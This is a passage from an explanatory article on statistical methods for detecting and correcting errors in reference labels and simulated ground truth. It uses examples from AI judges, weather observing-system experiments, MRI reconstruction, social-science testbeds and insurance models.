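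Recording errors must also be unrelated to the forecast for a given true outcome. Wessel and colleagues note that this assumption usually fails when an event is defined as exceeding a threshold, such as a temperature record. On a day just below the record, forecasters give a high probability and a small measurement error can produce a false positive, so false positives are more common when forecasts are high. They therefore corrected their weather scores using different error rates for different forecast probabilities. These scores are unbiased but no longer proper, because a forecaster can change which correction applies by changing the forecast. They also treat results as unreliable when 1 − a − b is below 0.05, since the formula then multiplies errors by more than 20.

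### Corrections without trusted labels

Evaluators can sometimes estimate judges' error rates without knowing any of the correct labels. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for doing this with doctors who had assessed the same patients. Applied to AI judges, the method starts with a rough estimate of each true label, such as the majority vote, and uses these labels to estimate each judge's error rates. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to the judges that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

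The method works because accurate judges agree with each other more often, if their errors are independent. Suppose each judge is correct with probability c, on right and wrong answers alike. Two judges agree when both are correct or both are wrong, which has a probability of

c² + (1 − c)².

If each pair of three judges agrees 68% of the time, their shared accuracy c could be 0.8 or 0.2, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 either way. The method settles on 0.8 by assuming that the judges are better than chance. With at least three judges, an evaluator can also work out a separate accuracy for each.

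Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two judges can be enough if they label two groups of cases with different shares of positives. For each group, the evaluator counts how often both judges say yes, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. These four shares add up to 100%, so each group gives three independent numbers, for a total of six. That matches the number of unknowns, which are each judge's sensitivity and specificity and the true share of positives in each group. But the method requires the judges to have the same error rates in both groups. When the groups are answers from two AI systems, this assumption can fail, as it did badly in Fiedler's biology test.

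AI judges trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, and these methods count the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose three judges are each correct 80% of the time, but share so many errors that each pair agrees 82% of the time. Since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, these methods would estimate their accuracy at 90%. If the judges made exactly the same mistakes, the estimate would be 100%.

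The two HarmBench classifiers described earlier disagreed on only 40 of about 600 replies because they shared many errors. An evaluator who assumed independent errors and equal accuracy would infer about 21 errors each, less than half the real average of 46. Adding more judges can reveal some patterns of dependence, but when every judge makes the same mistake, their labels look the same as if all of them were right.

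Another approach is to assume that judges have a particular bias, such as a preference for long answers, and correct for it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this can make results worse if the preference is justified. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, length correlated at 0.79 with human quality scores, and correcting for length made it harder to identify the best summaries. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the method found 58% of the top two answers without the correction and 52% with it. The correction helped on LLM-Bar, where the human labels did not favour length. An evaluator needs at least some trusted labels to tell whether the correction will help or hurt.

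### Errors in the trusted labels

Some sets of trusted labels come partly from models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 examples used to test judges of code quality, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Correcting a judge against all 54 would mostly bring it into line with that model and would leave any errors the two share uncorrected.

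Human labels contain errors too. Lee and colleagues treat people's judgments as the truth and assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. If those judgments can be wrong, both corrections estimate the share of answers that people would mark right, which may differ from the share that are right. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful and people mislabel 5% of replies in each direction. They would label 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.9% of replies harmful, and as they labelled more replies, a corrected result would approach 5.9% rather than 1%. Having several people label each reply would reduce this error, except on replies that mislead most people.

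## Testing the reference before relying on it

Meteorologists, medical-imaging researchers and actuaries often test their methods on simulated data. Some of their practices can reveal a faulty reference before anyone relies on the scores.

### The inverse crime

An *inverse problem* is the task of working out what caused a measurement, such as what arrangement of tissue produced the signals in an MRI scanner. To test a method for solving such problems, researchers often choose an answer, simulate the measurements it would produce, and check whether the method recovers it. If they simulate the measurements with the same model the method assumes, they commit an *inverse crime*. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) traces the term to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who warned that doing so makes the problem trivial.

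Suppose a sensor measuring a quantity p reads p + 0.2p², but the method assumes it reads p. If p is 0.5, the sensor reads 0.55 and the method's answer is 10% too high. A researcher who simulated the reading with the method's own formula would get 0.50 and find no error.

Wirgin argues that the inverse crime, testing a method on data generated by its own model, can still be useful because it can show that a problem has several solutions even when the model is exactly right. For example, the reflection of a single-frequency wave from a mirror is consistent with the mirror's true position, but also with other positions half a wavelength apart. A second frequency rules out the false ones. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, which covers imaging from electrical measurements, also treats this kind of test as a way to find bugs. A program that fails on data from its own model probably has a fault,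 but a pass is weak evidence that it will work on real data.

For later tests, that guide recommends an independent model, or at least a much finer grid that does not simply subdivide the method's own. According to *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), the noise, the scattering of light and the description of the surface should differ as well as the grid. Even then, the method will probably do better on simulations than on real data, because nature produces more kinds of error.

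*AdjointFlow* (2026) trained an AI method on simulated wave measurements and tested it on data from two cruder numerical solvers. Performance changed little, except on one set of test images with the crudest solver. The method therefore depends little on numerical details. However, all the solvers approximate the same equations, so the test could not reveal a mistake in the physics.

Real data can cause a similar problem if software has already processed them. *Subtle Data Crimes* (Tamir, Wang and Lustig, 2021) examined tests of algorithms that reconstruct MRI images from incomplete measurements. Researchers often download finished images, convert them back into artificial "raw" measurements, delete most of these and see how well an algorithm restores the image. But many scanners enlarge images by adding zeros around the raw measurements, which leaves the real ones concentrated in the centre.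 The tests usually keep more data from the centre, so in one example a test that kept 17% of all the data kept 38% of the real measurements. The padding lowered the measured errors of three kinds of algorithm by 26% to 42%.

Image compression had a similar effect. In one example, an AI algorithm's error was 30% lower on images with ordinary JPEG compression, although the reconstructions looked alike. The "gold standard" image had gone through the same compression, so the error score could not measure the lost detail.

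### Simulated weather for satellites that do not exist

A weather agency may want to know how much a proposed satellite would improve forecasts before paying for it. It can estimate this with an *observing-system simulation experiment*, or OSSE:

1. Run a detailed weather model for a year or more and treat the result, called the *nature run*, as the true weather.
2. Calculate what existing instruments and the new satellite would have measured in that weather, including realistic errors.
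3. Make forecasts with a different model, with and without the satellite's measurements.
4. Compare both sets of forecasts with the nature run.

*Future Observing System Simulation Experiments* (Hoffman and Atlas, 2016) describes a system that takes its two-year nature run from a NASA model and its forecasts from a different model, used by the US weather service. Ideally, the two models should differ from each other about as much as the forecast model differs from the real atmosphere. In a test, the forecast model predicted the nature run somewhat better than it predicted real weather, but the researchers judged the difference small enough to accept.

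Another recommended check is whether the simulation reproduces known results. An agency can remove an existing instrument's data from real forecasts, do the same in the simulation, and compare how much worse the forecasts become. Suppose removing weather balloons raises forecast errors by 4% in reality and 6% in the simulation. If the simulation shows a new satellite reducing errors by 3%, the agency could scale that estimate down to 2%. This adjustment assumes that the simulation exaggerates the value of balloons and satellites by the same proportion, which nobody can check before launch.

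Real data later confirmed some OSSE predictions, such as the relative value of two satellite instruments that measure ocean winds. But Atlas worked on many of these experiments, and the article's list of past OSSEs includes no failed predictions, so the list does not show how often the method works.

NOAA's *The OSSE checklist* warns of "DANGER" in using a reanalysis as the nature run. Where observations are scarce, a reanalysis is mostly model output, so simulated measurements there would add little to what a forecast model already predicts, and a new satellite would look less useful than it is.

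Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, used reanalyses as the truth for four AI weather models. They let each model run freely for 30 days, until its forecast errors had stopped growing. They then replaced its temperatures with the reanalysis values every six hours and checked whether its winds improved. Near the equator, errors in east–west wind about 5.5 km up fell by about 52% for Aurora, 31% for Prithvi WxC and 6% for FourCastNet V2, but rose by 8.5% for GraphCast.

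NOAA's objection matters less here, because the researchers wanted to know whether the models had learned how temperature and wind are related, not how useful a new satellite would be. But each model was trained on the reanalysis that also supplied the temperatures and the reference winds, so shared errors could have inflated its results. The researchers designed a check with temperatures from a different reanalysis but did not report the results. They also started every run from the same date, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

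### Identical and fraternal twins

In an *identical-twin* experiment, the same model produces both the nature run and the forecasts, but with different starting conditions or winds. A *fraternal-twin* experiment uses two versions of one model that differ in, for example, their resolution or their formulas for mixing. A *nonidentical-twin* experiment uses two separate models.

*Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments* (Yu, Fennel and colleagues, 2019) found that this choice can change which instruments look valuable. The study simulated the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The ROMS model made all the forecasts. The simulated ocean treated as the truth came from another ROMS run in the identical-twin experiment and from a different model, HYCOM, in the nonidentical one. The researchers gave the forecast model simulated satellite measurements of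 the sea surface, then added temperature and salinity profiles down to 1,000 metres. The table shows how much these data reduced the average error.

| Quantity and data used | Identical twin | Nonidentical twin |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, satellites only | 45% | 29% |
| Temperature, satellites and profiles | 50% | 33% |
| Salinity, satellites only | 21% | 11% |
| Salinity, satellites and profiles | 27% | 23% |
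| Currents, satellites only | 46% | 25% |
| Currents, satellites and profiles | 46% | 26% |

The identical twin experiment made satellites look much more useful than the nonidentical one did. When the two runs share a model, correcting the surface also corrects much of the water below, because both runs connect surface and depth in the same way. That leaves less error for the profiles to correct, and they reduced the salinity error by only a further 6 percentage points in the identical experiment, compared with 12 in the nonidentical one. An agency relying on the identical twin might spend too little on instruments that measure below the surface.

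In Yu and colleagues' averages, the profiles reduced the temperature error by a further 5 points in the identical twin experiment and 4 in the nonidentical one. These figures do not support their conclusion that the identical twin experiment underestimated the benefit of the profiles for temperature as well.

A standard check failed to reveal the problem. Halliwell (2014), who validated a fraternal-twin system for the same gulf, had proposed that errors in the simulation should grow about as fast as they do in reality. Yu and colleagues found that the forecast model's errors in sea surface height grew by 0.042 cm a day against real satellite data, 0.040 in the identical twin and 0.048 in the nonidentical one, so the identical twin matched reality more closely despite its bias. Comparing the benefit of adding data worked better, because the benefit in the nonidentical experiment was very similar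 to that in an earlier study with real measurements. Yu and colleagues did not test a fraternal twin, so their results do not show how much of the bias that less demanding design would remove.

### Societies with known rules

Social scientists can rarely confirm what caused an event in a real society. DARPA (2017), the US military's research agency, announced a program called Ground Truth to test social science methods on simulated societies whose builders knew the rules.

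*The Ground Truth program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes how four teams built simulated worlds: a city with 10,000 inhabitants, a financial system, a disaster and a geopolitical conflict. Separate research teams requested data from these worlds, using methods that ranged from interviews to statistical analysis and experiments. A test team relayed every message between the builders and researchers so that the builders could not reveal the rules. In each of three rounds, the researchers explained what caused what, predicted outcomes and recommended policies, which the builders then tried out.

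The answer key for each world was a diagram of variables connected by arrows. An arrow from A to B meant that the simulation used A to calculate B. The test team compared the diagrams with the simulations' code, because a missing arrow would have made a correct explanation count as wrong.

*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports results for the two research teams that took part throughout. Depending on the world and the round, the teams identified 6% to 62% of the variables but only 0% to 27% of the causal links. At least half of the variables they proposed were real, but at most 43% of the proposed links were. Between 4% and 75% of their predictions fell within the acceptable range, as did 25% to 100% of their policy recommendations.

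The scores for causal links are somewhat harsh, because a team that missed a variable automatically missed all its links. In the last round, the Johns Hopkins team found 58% of the financial world's variables and 15% of its links. If the links were spread evenly, about 34% (0.58²) of them would connect two variables the team had found, so it missed more than half of the links it could have found. Yet 75% of its predictions and 83% of its recommendations were acceptable. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a researcher has understood the causes.

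The program found no evidence that more data improved performance. A third research team analysed both the data the others had collected and the complete data from each world. With the complete data, its explanations were at least as good for the disaster and the conflict but worse on every measure for the financial system. This is only weak evidence that more data don't help, because there were few teams and the tasks changed between rounds.

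A problem with the conflict simulation's results prevented anyone from grading the predictions or policies for that world. The program also did not establish whether a method that succeeds in a simulated society would succeed in a real one. Naugle and colleagues suggest applying the same methods to a simulation and to the real system it represents, then comparing the results.

### Changing the reference model

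A method may do well against one reference model only because that model suits it. In *Ersatz Model Tests*, Jarvis, Sharpe and Smith (2016) propose testing financial models against many reference models. They call a fitted model an *ersatz model* because it substitutes for the unknown true one. Their interest came partly from the 2007–9 financial crisis, in which the insurer AIG lost five times an amount that its model gave a 0.05% chance of exceeding.

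The tester uses a reference model to generate a past and a future, fits the ersatz model to the past alone, and compares its forecasts with the generated future. She repeats this many times, first with one reference model and then with another. Jarvis and colleagues call the test a *consistency test* if the reference model satisfies the method's assumptions, and a *robustness test* if it violates them. A consistency test is a deliberate inverse crime, and its results are useful as long as they are not taken as evidence of robustness.

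One of their examples is an insurer with ten years of claims that average 100. It wants to hold enough money to cover the claims in 99.5% of years. It assumes that claims follow an *exponential distribution*, in which larger claims are steadily less likely. The simplest method treats the observed average as exact and gives a required amount of 530. A Bayesian method, which allows for uncertainty about the average, gives 699.

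A consistency test favours the Bayesian method. If claims are exponentially distributed, the simple method's limit is too low in (1 + 5.298/10)⁻¹⁰ = 1.4% of cases, almost three times the intended 0.5%, which the Bayesian method matches exactly.

But the Bayesian method works less well when rare catastrophes are possible. Suppose each year also has a 2% chance of a catastrophe that costs 20 times the average ordinary year. Most ten-year records contain no catastrophe, so the insurer usually sets its limit too low to cover one. Claims then exceed the Bayesian limit in about 2.2% of years, more than four times as often as intended.

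The tester has to decide which reference models are realistic, and another expert might choose differently. She also has to refit the method to thousands of simulated histories. This can be slow, and it is hard if the method includes human judgement, as the Bank of England's inflation forecasts do.

### Reporting a simulation study

Morris, White and Crowther's 2019 tutorial on simulation studies recommends planning and reporting them under five headings, abbreviated as *ADEMP*. A study of the correction for judges' errors described earlier might report:

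- Aims: to find out whether the Rogan–Gladen correction works with 200 human labels.
- Data-generating mechanisms: a system that answers half the questions correctly, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.
- Estimand, the quantity to estimate: the system's accuracy, which is 50%.
- Methods: the corrected and uncorrected results.
- Performance measures: the average error, and the *coverage*, which is the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value.

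A report should also give the *Monte Carlo error*, the uncertainty that comes from running a limited number of simulations. If the true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(0.95 × 0.05/100) = 2.2 percentage points with 100 simulations and 0.5 points with 2,000. A measured coverage of 92% would therefore be weak evidence of a fault with 100 simulations but strong evidence with 2,000.

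The true value can have Monte Carlo error too, because researchers may have to estimate it by simulation rather than set it directly in the program. Suppose a simulated drug raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 50% in older patients and from 50% to 80% in younger ones. In each group, it multiplies the odds of recovery by 4. If the groups are equally large, the overall recovery rate rises from 35% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by only 3.45. If researchers studying the drug's effect on the whole population used 4 as the true value, they would judge a correct method to be wrong.

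With two groups, the researcher can calculate the true value, 3.45, by hand, but a continuous variable such as age makes this harder. Morris's *Learning the truth in simulation studies* compares several solutions. Many researchers simulate one very large dataset and estimate the true value from it. Any error in that estimate makes unbiased methods look biased.

A better approach, *Monte Carlo integration*, still simulates patients but averages their chances of recovery instead of randomly deciding whether each one recovers. In the example, with 10,000 untreated patients, this reduces the standard error of the recovery rate from 0.48 to 0.15 percentage points. The remaining error comes from randomly drawing the patients' ages.

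*Gaussian quadrature* calculates the chance of recovery at a few carefully chosen ages and takes a weighted average, instead of using random draws. Ocampo, McCaw and Morris (2026), in *Revealing the Truth*, tried it in four applications and found that it was accurate and took negligible computing time. A more accurate estimate of the true value makes the comparison of methods fairer, but it doesn't make the simulation more realistic.

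### How much error would reverse the result?

An evaluator who does not know how large the reference error is can still work out how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is a *reversal analysis*. Suppose a judge passes 62% of system A's answers and 58% of system B's. The *net labelling error* for each system is the share of its answers that the judge wrongly passes minus the share that it wrongly fails. Then

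true lead of A = 4 points − (net error for A − net error for B).

If the judge overstates both systems' accuracy by 10 points, A still leads by 4. But if it overstates A's accuracy by 4 points more than B's, the systems are equally accurate, and any larger difference puts B ahead. With 1,000 answers from each system, B would be ahead if the judge passed 61 of A's wrong answers, failed 20 of A's right ones, and made errors on B's answers that cancelled out.

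If the evaluator doesn't know which way the judge's errors go, they can be sure that A is better only if the judge is wrong on fewer than 2% of each system's answers. At 2%, the judge could overstate A's score by 2 points and understate B's by 2, which would account for A's whole 4-point lead.

The next step is to ask whether the judge's error rates could plausibly differ enough between the systems to explain the lead. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both systems and its specificity is 0.7 for B. B's measured accuracy of 58% then implies a true accuracy of (0.58 − 0.3)/0.6 = 46.7%. A would have the same true accuracy if the judge's specificity for A were 0.625, which would lower Youden's J from 0.6 to 0.525. In Fiedler's biology test, one judge's J differed between two models by 0.29, almost four times as much. A 4-point lead is therefore not secure unless people have checked some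 of the judge's labels for both systems.

Even a few hundred checks may not be enough. If the judge is wrong on 20% of each system's answers and its errors roughly balance, 200 human labels per system measure the difference in net error to within about 9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Measuring it to within 4 points would take about 960 per system.

| Practice | Error it detects | Error it misses | Cost |
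|---|---|---|---|
| Generating test data with a different model | A method that works only under its own assumptions | Mistakes that both models share | Building or borrowing a second model |
| Reproducing known real results | A simulation that exaggerates or understates familiar effects | Errors that affect only the new instrument or system | Matching experiments with real and simulated data |
| Comparing a weather reconstruction with station readings | Errors that come from the reconstruction's model | Faulty instruments, and errors in places without stations | Collecting and matching the readings |
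| Comparing rankings with leaderboards of real events | A simulated test that ranks systems very differently from real events | Agreement that comes only from general capability | Running the same systems on both tests |
| Giving researchers a simulated society with hidden rules | Methods that predict well but get the causes wrong | Differences between simulated and real societies | Several teams working for years |
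| Varying the reference model | A result that depends on one reference model | Conditions that none of the reference models include | Refitting the method up to thousands of times |
| Reporting with ADEMP and Monte Carlo error | An unclear target, or too few simulations | An unrealistic simulation | Some planning, and perhaps more simulations |
| Calculating the true value by quadrature | Random error in the value used as the truth | A precise answer to the wrong question | Some mathematics and little computing |
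| Checking a trusted sample | A judge's average error on each system | Mistakes that people make too | Hundreds of human labels per system |
| Reversal analysis | A lead that a small difference in reference error would overturn | Whether that difference actually exists | A few minutes of arithmetic |
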